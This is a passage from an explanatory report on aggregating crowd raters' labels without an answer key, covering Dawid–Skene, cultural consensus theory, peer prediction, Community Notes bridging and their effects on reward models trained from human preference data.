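If a person's accuracy *q* is 0.7, someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of questions, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. More accurate people therefore agree more with others when those others are right more than half the time. If *q* is 0.3, the figures are 34% and 46%, so judging people by agreement makes the more accurate one look worse.

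Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four datasets where they could check the answers. The correlation between a person's accuracy and their average agreement with others was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, and 0.84 for both 90 geopolitical forecasters and 99 people comparing the sizes of cities. Twenty to 30 answers per person were enough to identify the good performers, whose answers were similar, while the poor performers were wrong in many different ways.

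That is strong evidence for questions on which the majority is usually right. But when the majority was wrong, people who agreed more with others were not more accurate. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't find the people who can solve these cases, and they suggest that the surprisingly popular rule might help.

Agreement can also mislead when nearly every answer is right. In the mixed batch from the previous section, 40% of messages are openly insulting, 10% contain the obscure insult and 50% are harmless. Insiders are always right, and outsiders are wrong only about the obscure insults, so the raters' average accuracy is 93%. Yet an insider agrees with the other raters 93% of the time on average, compared with 97% for an outsider. Outsiders agree more often because they all make the same mistakes. Kurvers and colleagues warn that their result can break down when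 answers are more closely correlated in some subgroups than in others. They found no sign of this in their four datasets, but a developer should expect it when one community knows something that others don't.

### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

The best-known algorithm for judging raters without an answer key comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to measure mistakes in patients' medical records. For yes-or-no items, it works like this:

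1. For each item, take the share of raters who answered yes as the first estimate of the probability that yes is correct.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth for now, and estimate how often each rater says yes when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Re-estimate the probability of each answer *t* for each item. It is proportional to π(t) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, aⱼ), where π(t) is how common answer *t* is overall and Cⱼ(t, aⱼ) is the probability that rater *j* would give the answer they gave if *t* were correct.
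4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Separate error rates for yes and no can reveal, for example, a rater who never misses an insult but often flags harmless jokes.

In the earlier batch, half the items are insults that sound like compliments and half are rough-sounding jokes. The 30 insiders are always right about them and the 70 outsiders are always wrong. The vote therefore gives each wrong answer a probability of 70%. Judged against those probabilities, outsiders appear to be right 70% of the time and insiders 30%. In step 3, all 100 raters then count in favour of the wrong answer, because an insider's yes now counts as evidence for no. The odds in favour of the wrong answer are (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁶ to one. In the next round, the outsiders appear to be always right and the insiders always wrong, and nothing changes after that.

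The opposite conclusion, that the outsiders are always wrong, would fit the answers equally well. The algorithm reaches the majority's version because it starts from the vote.

However, the algorithm doesn't always side with the majority. The table shows what it does with three batches when it starts from vote shares.

| Messages | How the 70 outsiders answer | Labels the algorithm settles on | How the 30 insiders appear |
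|---|---|---|---|
| Half misleading insults, half misleading jokes | Wrong on every message | All wrong | Always wrong |
| Half obscure insults, half harmless | No to every message | All correct | Always right |
| 40% open insults, 10% obscure insults, 50% harmless | Wrong only on the obscure insults | Obscure insults marked harmless | Too quick to say yes |

In the second batch, outsiders say no to every message, so the algorithm learns to treat their answers as uninformative. Only the insiders' answers vary, so it relies on those. This depends on starting from the vote shares. If a developer starts from the winning answers instead, every message begins as a certain no, and the algorithm never corrects it.

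In the third batch, the outsiders earn a good record on the openly insulting messages. The algorithm therefore gives weight to their ratings of the obscure messages too, and estimates that the insiders wrongly flag one harmless message in six. Most real batches are probably more like this one.

### Looking for a core of experts

Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, try to find a small group of experts among many people who are guessing. They rely on the fact that people who know the answers will often agree with each other, while people who guess will scatter. Their procedure has three steps:

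1. For every pair of raters, count the questions on which they gave the same answer.
2. Link each pair, with a stronger link the less likely it is that two raters with an average rate of agreement would match that often.
3. Remove the rater with the weakest total links to the others, and repeat until one rater is left. The expert core is the group at the stage where its weakest member had the strongest total.

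The developer can hold a vote within the core or use a method called Top-2, which starts with the last two raters left. If they disagree on a question, the method adds the next most reliable raters one at a time until two raters give the same answer.

Kawase and colleagues tested these methods on six multiple-choice quizzes that required specialist knowledge. Each quiz had 20 to 36 questions and 36 to 111 crowd workers, who answered every question.

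| Quiz | Majority vote | Vote within the core | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 67% | 75% |
| English | 47% | 40% | 73% |
| Information technology | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Medicine | 67% | 97% | 94% |
| Pokémon | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 55% | 65% | 90% |

The results for medicine and Pokémon are impressive, and nobody had to say who the experts were. But the quizzes had four to six options per question, so people who didn't know an answer could choose different wrong ones. That can't happen on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

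The theory behind the method also assumes that non-experts choose at random, which would make the 30 insiders stand out from the 70 outsiders. But if the outsiders all misread the phrase in the same way, they agree with each other as strongly as the insiders do, and there are more of them. The procedure then removes the insiders first, and the "expert core" consists of the 70 people who don't know the phrase. This also happens in the mixed batch.

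### Reliability scores in current practice

According to *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025), developers still score raters using agreement, gold questions or versions of the Dawid–Skene algorithm, and all three methods have produced better classifiers than trusting everyone equally.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid–Skene approach to comparisons of language models' responses. One of their datasets had 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. They estimated each rater's reliability and the most likely preference for each pair of responses, dropped pairs that came out as ties, and gave disputed pairs less weight in training. With equally reliable raters, a three-to-two split gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous choice.

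In most tests, models trained this way did better against GPT-4 than models trained on ordinary merged labels. For example, one small model's win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On a benchmark of harder questions, scores rose in 10 of 12 comparisons and fell slightly in the other two.

These benchmarks measure general quality, so they can't show whether the method kept the judgments of people with unusual knowledge. It may have lost some, because the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%, and such knowledge would show up in the pairs that raters dispute. A second dataset didn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label for an item as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method still helped, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from discarding disputed pairs rather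 than from knowing which people are reliable.

Other researchers object to any use of agreement to judge raters on subjective tasks. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, warn that outlier filters can silence minority views and create an echo chamber. In their example, raters from two countries at war might disagree even about which side is winning. If most of the raters come from one country, a filter will remove the others. Dataset builders have similar worries, and one interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions". Builders may still feel pressure to use agreement scores, because reviewers can take low agreement as a sign of poor data.

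Coyne notes that Anthropic's researchers, in work published in 2022, chose raters mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They banned a few who did very poor work, but did not filter by agreement.

Dutta and colleagues propose testing whether raters are consistent with themselves. They show a language model ten of a rater's labels and ask it to predict the rest. If its predictions are poor, they treat the rater as inconsistent and remove them. On two datasets of offensive comments, this filter kept about 70% and 55% of the raters. In both, a model predicted the views of Democrats, Republicans and independents better after this filter than after CrowdTruth, a filter based on agreement. The two filters removed quite different people.

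This is fairer to a consistent minority, but it may not protect insiders. An insider says yes to a message with the phrase and no to a very similar message without it. If a language model can't interpret the phrase, it may treat the two messages as the same, which would make her labels look unpredictable. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and that language models may miss cultural nuances.

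The choice of filter can change many labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has yet shown whether the reversed labels train better reward models.

### Protecting, building and faking a record

Raters who know that their record affects their work or influence have a reason to protect it. In the mixed batch, an insider who hides what she knows about the obscure phrase raises her agreement with other raters from 93% to 97%. If the platform gives less work to anyone below 95%, she gets less work for answering honestly. A record based on gold questions removes this pressure only if the gold answers are right about the phrase.

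Raters can also learn to recognise the gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that when the pool is small, workers notice the repeats and flag them. They can then take care only on those items.

Someone who wants to influence particular labels can build a good reputation on easy items and use it to sway contested ones. Suppose honest raters are right on 80% of gold questions, which gives them a weight of 1.39, while a group of more careful attackers reaches 98%, for a weight of 3.89. Among 100 raters of a contested message, 27 attackers can then outweigh 73 honest raters who all oppose them, whereas a simple vote would require 51 attackers. The attackers' false answers may never lower their scores, because contested messages are the least likely to have a gold answer. As with meta-probability weighting, capping the weights would limit the damage but also the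 influence of real experts.

One person with several accounts can do even more harm, especially when the record depends on agreement. Suppose 90 honest raters are each right 80% of the time on 50 yes-or-no questions, and someone else runs ten accounts that all give the same random answers. The ten accounts always agree with each other, while two honest raters agree only 68% of the time. By Kawase and colleagues' formula, the fake accounts become the expert core. Identical answers are easy to spot, but an attacker could vary them slightly, so platforms also need to check that each account belongs to a different person.

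Newcomers have the opposite problem: they may know a great deal but have no record. In Huang and colleagues' dataset with 227 raters, the raters with the lowest reliability scores were mostly people who had labelled very few items, so the scores reflected a lack of data rather than poor work. Budescu and Chen suggest giving everyone the same starting weight and gradually replacing it with their record. This is sensible, but it lets someone with a bad record start again under a new name. If newcomers start with no weight, a developer will ignore an insider who joins to label a few messages about her own community.

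### Separate weights for separate subjects

Most of these methods, like McCoy and Prelec's model, give each person a single level of expertise. But people often know one subject and not another. Among the professional forecasters in Budescu and Chen's study, 41% improved the crowd's predictions of either inflation or growth but not both, and 27% improved both. Another group of forecasters had poor scores overall but made useful contributions for long stretches, perhaps because they relied on evidence that was informative only at certain times. *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation* notes that removing a rater can reduce accuracy if everyone else is wrong about the part of the subject that rater knows.

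A developer can therefore keep a separate record for each subject. When Budescu and Chen did this for their volunteers, their method closed 46% of the gap to a perfect score on policy questions and 18% on economics questions. On later events, it still helped with policy but did worse than the plain average on economics.

In the 30/70 example, separate gold questions for the neighbourhood's messages would give insiders a large positive weight and outsiders a negative one. But each subject would need its own gold questions. If a developer can give each rater only 20 and has ten subjects, each rater answers two per subject, which is far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy.

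Sorting messages by subject can also fix the Dawid–Skene algorithm's mistakes. If the developer removes the openly insulting messages from the mixed batch, outsiders say no to everything that remains and no longer get credit for recognising easy insults. The algorithm, starting from vote shares, then gives the insiders more weight and labels every message correctly. But it would do the same for 30 people who believed a false rumour. Simple agreement scores don't improve, because on the remaining messages an insider agrees with other raters 88% of the time and an outsider 95%.

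The developer also has to choose the subjects. "Insults" would be too broad, because it would again group the obscure phrase with the open insults. "Messages from this neighbourhood" would work, but only a developer who already suspected that the neighbourhood had its own usage would think of it.

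## When different groups hold different answers

A minority can be right only if the question has a right answer. In the earlier dispute over joking insults between friends, 30 raters think such an insult is demeaning and 70 think it isn't. They all understand the words, so there is no hidden expertise to find.

The surprisingly popular rule still picks one answer, and that answer can change even if nobody's values do. If the raters predict on average that 20% will answer yes, the rule picks yes. If everyone then learned from news coverage of the dispute how common the stricter view is, the mean prediction might rise to 35%, and the rule would pick no. The Dawid–Skene algorithm can make a different mistake. If most of the batch is uncontested, it treats the 30 who answered yes as raters who say yes too easily.

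### Testing whether there is one answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they study a community. They don't know the answers to their questions, or whom to believe when the people they interview disagree. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates each person's cultural competence, the probability that they know the community's answer to a question and aren't guessing.

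The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently given that key, and that each person is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions. For yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

1. For each pair of people, find the share of questions, M, on which they gave the same answer.
2. Correct for lucky matches by calculating 2M − 1. Two people who only guess will match half the time, which gives zero.
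3. Under the assumptions, each corrected figure equals one person's competence multiplied by the other's. Find the competences that best fit all the pairs.
4. Use the competences to weight people's answers and work out the most probable answer key.

Suppose Ana and Ben match on 78% of questions, Ana and Cem on 70%, and Ben and Cem on 67.5%. Corrected for guessing, these figures are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Ana's competence is √(0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35) = 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for Ben and 0.5 for Cem. Ana knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 90% of the time. Ben is right 85% of the time and Cem 75%. If Ana says yes to a question and the other two say no, the odds are 17 to 9 that the answer is no.

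Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method got one answer wrong, on a question most of the students also got wrong. With answers from only four students, two of them weak, it got 37 of the 40 right.

McCoy and Prelec object that models of this kind assume the consensus answer is correct. This is a serious flaw for questions about state capitals, but it matters less for questions about a community's own usage, because if the people in a neighbourhood agree that a phrase is an insult, it is an insult there.

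Unlike the Dawid–Skene algorithm, the theory also includes a test of whether a shared answer key exists. If everyone is answering from the same key, a single factor (competence) should explain most of the pattern of matches. That factor should be positive for everyone and several times as large as the next.

Romney and colleagues applied the test to data that Weller had collected in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second only 8%. But when 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. The team then tested the other 12 people alone, in case they shared an answer key, and again found no single factor. It concluded that these people had no common set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines,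 so it did not produce one.

This is a useful warning sign, but it can miss a disagreement about only some of the questions. In the mixed batch from the previous section, the 30 insiders and 70 outsiders agree on 90% of the messages and differ on the 10% that contain the obscure phrase. The first factor would be about 11 times as large as the second, so the batch would easily pass. The outsiders would get competences of about 0.98 and the insiders about 0.89, and the answer key would mark the obscure insults as harmless. The same would happen if the contested 10% were jokes between friends. If the two groups agreed on only half the messages, the first factor would be 2.3 times as large as the second, and a developer would probably notice.

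### Several answer keys

Anders and Batchelder extended cultural consensus theory in 2012 to groups with different answer keys. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) describes that work and applies the idea to answers on a continuous scale. In its model, each person belongs to one group and answers from that group's key. One of the paper's examples is members of opposing political parties answering the same policy questions.

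The method relies on a formula for the correlation between two people's answers:

correlation = (first person with their own key) × (second person with their own key) × (one key with the other).

Suppose two people's answers have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with their own groups' keys. The correlation between their answers is 0.72 if they belong to the same group, but 0.36 if they belong to groups whose keys have a correlation of 0.5. In a model with only one key, the lower correlation would imply that at least one of them knew less.

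Anders and colleagues count the factors that stand out before the rest tail off, and use this as a first estimate of the number of groups. They then fit a model that sorts people into that many groups and estimates an answer key for each group and the competence of each person. Finally, they check whether data simulated from the model has the same pattern of factors as the real data.

In the dispute about jokes, this could produce one key for the 30 and another for the 70. A developer could also identify careless raters more fairly, because someone who consistently follows the minority's key would score high on competence, while someone who clicks at random would score low under either key.

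But the model would also produce two keys for insiders and outsiders. The outsiders would change their minds if someone explained the phrase, while the 70 who tolerate jokes between friends would not, but the answers don't show this difference. The model can therefore detect that groups disagree, but not whether the cause is knowledge or values.

It also puts each person in one group for every question, although someone might side with one group on religion and another on immigration. A developer would need many answers from the same people on one subject, which datasets with a few raters per item rarely provide. According to *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the original theory to language models, machine learning researchers have made little use of it so far.

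### Paying each group by its own pattern

Payment rules can also allow for groups. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, point out that people from different social communities may disagree about whether a headline is offensive. They extend correlated agreement, which uses one table of matching answers for the whole crowd. The extended version works like this:

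1. Sort raters into clusters according to how they answer.
2. For each pair of clusters, work out which answers tend to go together on the same item.
3. Pair each rater with another at random, and score them using the table for their two clusters. As before, add a point for a match on the same item and subtract one for a match on different items.

If two clusters usually disagree, a yes from one can count as matching a no from the other. In the earlier case, outsiders misread every message and an honest insider averaged −0.20. With separate clusters, her yes matches every outsider's no to the same message, and her average rises to +0.50.

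However, she could also earn +0.50 by reversing all her answers and joining the outsiders' cluster. The proof guarantees only that honesty earns about as much as any other strategy and more than ignoring the items. The outsiders earn +0.50 too, so the payments no longer indicate who is right. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar case in which a contrarian student gives good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones. Their rule can treat the contrarian's E as agreeing with an accurate student's A, and pay both.

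Clusters don't help insiders in the mixed batch. The two groups agree on most messages, so a yes from one still counts as matching a yes from the other. An honest yes to the obscure phrase earns −0.13, just as it did without clusters.

Clustering greatly reduces the amount of data required. A developer with 100 raters would need 4,950 tables to cover every pair of people, but only three to cover two clusters. However, people in a cluster are never exactly alike, so some may gain by answering dishonestly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this gain from eight existing datasets with between 10 and 766 raters. When the number of clusters was 15% of the number of raters, the average rater could gain less than 20% of what they would earn by answering honestly. A gain close to 20% could still tempt some people. The estimate was calculated without paying anyone, and it assumed that the developer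 had enough data to get the tables right.

### Asking people to answer for another group

A developer can name a group and ask outsiders how its members would answer, instead of inferring groups from the answers. This method, called vicarious annotation, differs from the meta-predictions in earlier sections, which were about the whole crowd.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether each comment offended them, then predicted whether it would offend people with different politics. If one group can predict another's answers well, a developer may need fewer raters from the second group.

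The table shows how closely the predictions match the target group's own answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column shows how much members of the target group agreed with each other.

| Who predicted for whom | Agreement with the target group's answers | Agreement within the target group |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.14 | 0.18 |
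| Independents for Democrats | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Democrats for Independents | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Republicans for Independents | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Independents predicted both parties' answers better than the parties predicted each other's. Their predictions agreed with party members' answers at least as well as the members agreed among themselves. This may be because people predicting a group's answers imagine a typical member, while real members differ from one another. But all these figures are low, and the differences between them are small.

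When people answered for themselves, Independents agreed most, both with each other and with everyone else. Republicans agreed least with each other, and Democrats agreed least with other groups. The results for gender were less clear, because men agreed with each other slightly more than women did (0.18 against 0.16), but this reversed in a second dataset.

Party labels also hid differences. When Pandita and colleagues compared each group's most popular answers with everyone else's, agreement was 0.32 for Democrats and 0.41 for women, but only 0.09 for Democratic women. A developer who collected one answer from Democrats and another from women would have had little idea what Democratic women thought.

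The team also examined what happens when a developer removes supposedly poor raters. It used CrowdTruth, a framework that scores raters by how much they agree with others while allowing for ambiguous items, and removed the 25 raters who scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These raters came in nearly equal numbers from the three political groups. Agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.24 among Democrats, from 0.14 to 0.17 among Republicans and from 0.21 to 0.25 among Independents, but fell from 0.15 to 0.11 among Independent women.

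Most of this increase comes from the method itself, since removing people who disagree leaves a crowd that agrees more. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge this and describe CrowdTruth as an algorithm "designed to dissolve disagreements". In the second dataset, a sample of 5,000 social media comments, 12 of the 17 raters removed were Republicans, and agreement among the remaining Republicans rose from 0.19 to 0.31. Those 12 may have been careless, or they may have held views that few other raters shared, and there is no way to tell which from their scores.

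Pandita and colleagues think vicarious annotation resembles the Bayesian truth serum, because both ask people about others' answers. But they think the truth serum suits offensive posts less well, because it needs experts to agree on one truth and such posts may have several valid answers. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as a sign of expertise, which assumes there is a true state of the world that some raters gave a higher probability than others did. The objection is too strong if it also covers the payment itself, which Prelec designed for subjective questions and which can reward honest opinions.

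Vicarious answers, in which people predict how another group would answer, could help a developer separate differences in knowledge from differences in values, which the group-finding methods can't do. Suppose residents of a neighbourhood say a message demeans someone, and outsiders say it doesn't. If the outsiders correctly predict the residents' answer, they have probably understood the message and judged it differently. If they expect the residents to call it harmless too, they have probably missed something. The developer should also check the same outsiders' predictions on harmless messages, because someone who thinks the residents take offence at everything would predict their answer correctly here without understanding the message.

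This requires the developer to know which group to ask about. It is also a poor reason to replace insiders with outsiders who predict well on average. Even when the budget is limited, Pandita and colleagues warn against hiring more Independents where people use dog whistles, which are coded remarks that most readers don't notice. Outsiders who have never heard an insult can't predict how people will react to it.

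### Requiring opposed groups to agree

Another response is to accept an answer only if people who normally disagree both support it. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X originally used a simple majority, but in February 2022 it switched to a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement across opposed groups, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

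Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the algorithm. It scores ratings as 1, 0.5 or 0 and predicts each one with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors raises the predicted rating. The note's intercept, iₙ, represents the support that viewpoint doesn't explain. X generally shows a note to the public only if this intercept is above 0.40, though it also applies other checks.

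The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors, so the algorithm attributes support to viewpoint where possible.

As a simplified case, suppose there are two camps, at +1 and −1, every rating is either 1 (helpful) or 0, μ + iᵤ is 0.5 for every rater, and there are no penalties. The intercept is then the average of the two camps' shares of helpful ratings, minus 0.5.

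| Camp A rates the note helpful | Camp B rates the note helpful | Note intercept | Note factor | Passes 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 30% | 30% | −0.20 | 0 | No |

The sizes of the camps don't affect the note's intercept. If 900 people in camp A and 100 in camp B rated the second note, 90% of its ratings would be positive, but its intercept would still be zero. A large camp therefore can't get a note published just by outnumbering a small one.

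It doesn't protect knowledge that only one group has. Suppose a note correctly explains that a post contains the obscure insult. If camp A knows the phrase but camp B has never heard it and rejects the note, the second row shows the result. If 30% of each camp knows the phrase, the third row shows the result. X wouldn't publish the note in either case.

But unlike a yes-or-no label, a note can contain evidence, so an explanation of the phrase may persuade outsiders who read it. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites research in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times as high for notes that linked to an outside source. Insiders therefore have a better chance with notes than they would if the same algorithm merged simple labels, as long as outsiders can check the explanation and trust its source.

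People may differ in their trust of institutions in a way the algorithm doesn't record. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its core model to 212.9 million ratings that X made public in June 2026, using two scales of viewpoint instead of one. The first matched left and right in politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream media. Adding the second scale improved predictions of ratings they had held back from the model.

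They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. They acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But a model with one scale records only that these notes had little appeal, not that people at one end of the second scale found them helpful.

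Most notes never reach the public. Selvam and colleagues report that, of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, X rated 7.9% helpful and 4.0% unhelpful, while the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. Small language communities may have too few raters to show agreement between camps. X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, which suggests that the shortage of raters was the main problem.

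*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites early evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. It also points out that a misleading post can spread while ratings are being collected, and that bridging can't help when nobody writes a note. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that coordinated accounts could make some weaker notes appear to have support from opposed groups. X has added defences against this.

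Raters may also adapt to the system. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters towards the majority's view. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead weight people by demonstrated reliability, which brings back the problem of who writes the gold questions.

### One answer, several answers or the disagreement

Community Notes either publishes a note or doesn't, while cultural consensus theory with several groups gives an answer for each group. A developer can also keep every rater's answer and report how the raters were divided. No algorithm can choose among these outputs for the developer, because the choice depends on what the answer is for and whose judgment ought to count.

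A platform must either delete a message or leave it up, so if the dispute is about values, somebody has to decide whose values will prevail. Jury learning at least makes that decision visible. Requiring agreement between camps is also a choice about values, because it gives each camp something close to a veto and leaves things as they are when neither side gives way. That is reasonable for deciding which notes to attach to posts, but it would be worse for deciding which insults to remove, since the people who use an insult could block its removal.

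Separate answers for each group suit a question like "Would people in this community find the remark offensive?" They are less suitable when the groups are too broad, as the results for Democratic women show. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) makes a similar criticism of tests of AI systems' cultural knowledge, several of which use majority votes as the correct answers to questions about social norms. One of these, Social Chemistry 101, collected explanations that showed people reasoning in different ways, but its models were still trained on the most common answers. The paper argues for methods that keep disagreement visible, and warns that broad demographic labels can hide it again.

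Reporting the disagreement is the most accurate option when people understand a message but judge it differently. It can mislead when one side has missed something. If a developer reports that 30% of raters find the obscure phrase demeaning and 70% don't, readers may mistake a gap in knowledge for a difference of opinion. Publishing a few raters' reasons with the percentages would let readers see which it was.

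Developers can put off this choice by storing each rater's answer. They can later use those answers to calculate a single label or one answer per group, but they can't recover individual answers from a merged label.

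## Using these methods to collect feedback for language models

A developer who stores every rater's answer can choose a rule later, but only if the data also contains whatever that rule needs. The developer can't reconstruct raters' predictions afterwards, or build a record for raters whose identities weren't kept. The table shows what each method needs when raters choose between two options, such as two responses.

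| Method | Raters per comparison | Extra question | Pay | Stored record | What it gives the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular rule | About 20, if 30% have the knowledge | Share who will choose each option | Flat | None | One label |
| Meta-probability weighting | Enough to include several knowledgeable people | Own probability and expected average | Flat | None | A probability |
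| Bayesian truth serum | A large crowd, or three in the small-group version | Share who will choose each option | By score | None | Scores for raters |
| Peer prediction without predictions | At least two | None | By score | Answers to many shared items | Scores for raters |
| Reputation weights | At least three for the weights to matter much | None | Flat or with a bonus | Gold answers or many past answers | A weighted vote or a probability |

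### How many raters, for how much money

Few datasets have 20 raters per comparison. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges of very long videos, showed each pair of answers to three Mechanical Turk workers and paid them an average of $8.23 an hour. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also used three people per pair and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

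Image datasets can have more raters per item. *HPSv3* (2025) collected scores from 9 to 19 people per image, but it also set an agreement threshold of 0.9, which can hide what a minority knows, as the filtering in NVIDIA's dataset can.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items from each of two datasets and spent an average of 56 to 57 seconds on each item. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. Developers can easily underestimate these times. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), 20 simple choices took people 26 minutes instead of the planned ten, so they earned $3.33 an hour instead of $8.70. A developer who adds a question about other people's answers should time it in a pilot first.

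Recognised experts cost far more than ordinary crowd workers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports typical rates of $100 to $150 an hour for legal annotators hired through a data company, or about $2 for a one-minute judgment. Under a method that finds experts without naming them in advance, people with rare knowledge would earn the ordinary crowd rate unless the payment rule rewards that knowledge.

### Why one or two raters are not enough

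With one rater, the chosen answer has 100% of the vote. That is more than any prediction below 100%, so the surprisingly popular rule returns the rater's answer. With two raters who disagree, each answer has 50% of the vote, so only their predictions matter, and the rule picks the answer they expected to be less popular.

The formula still produces an output in both cases, but one or two people can't show how common an answer is in the crowd, so the output isn't a surprisingly popular answer in any useful sense. In the 30/70 example, the rule would choose yes whenever either of two raters said yes, but it would still miss the 49% of insults for which both raters were outsiders.

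### Twenty raters for the contested items

A developer can save money by using a large panel only where raters disagree. Suppose there are 40,000 comparisons, about as many as in NVIDIA's dataset, and each answer costs 30 cents, the rate in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. Three raters per comparison cost $36,000. The developer then sends the 2,000 contested comparisons (5%) to 20 new raters, who also predict each other's answers. If adding the prediction question doubles the time and the pay, this step adds $24,000. Asking 20 raters both questions about all 40,000 comparisons would cost $480,000.

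Twenty raters is an awkward number for the 30/70 example because the rule then requires only two yes answers to flag a message. It misses under 1% of the insults but flags 21% of harmless messages. With 23 raters, the rule requires three yes answers. It then misses under 2% of the insults and flags only 7% of harmless messages. The three extra raters would cost $3,600.

Choosing the right 5% is harder. As before, the first three raters all miss the insult 34% of the time, and the item then won't look contested. Raters also disagreed about 39% of the pairs in *Diverging Preferences*, so a budget for investigating 5% would leave out most of the disputes.

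Disagreement between language models offers another way to choose. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to decide where human experts should focus when they revise labelling instructions. This can catch items that the first human raters missed, but not a phrase that every model misreads in the same way. A developer could also send 200 randomly chosen unanimous items to the larger panel, for $2,400, to estimate how often the first three raters all missed something.

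The money may be better spent on explanations, which can expose a false rumour. Asking one rater on each side of the 2,000 contested items to spend five minutes explaining their answer would cost about $6,300 at the same hourly rate, roughly a quarter of the price of 20 new raters.

### What the reward model learns from each label

Suppose raters compare two responses, and only response B contains the insult. The 30 who recognise it prefer A, and the other 70 prefer B. A reward model gives the responses scores r(A) and r(B), and usually turns the difference into a probability, p, that A is better:

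p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the target probability is t, training reduces the loss

−t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p).

For this comparison alone, the loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = log(t / (1 − t)). Training on the vote share sets t to 0.30, which gives a difference of −0.85. The model therefore learns to score the insulting response higher than A, though by a smaller margin than if it were trained on the majority label. With the 0.79 that meta-probability weighting gave in the earlier example, the difference is +1.32, and the model learns to score A higher.

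Giving a disputed item less weight doesn't change its target. If a developer keeps the majority's label and halves the item's weight, the item still pushes the model towards B, but half as hard. The surprisingly popular rule would set t to 1, which treats the minority's answer as certain. A cautious developer could use a less extreme target, such as 0.8, and adjust it after checking a sample of these labels.

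The truth serum and peer prediction don't provide a target. They affect what raters report, and the developer still has to merge the reports.

### Short records and awkward payments

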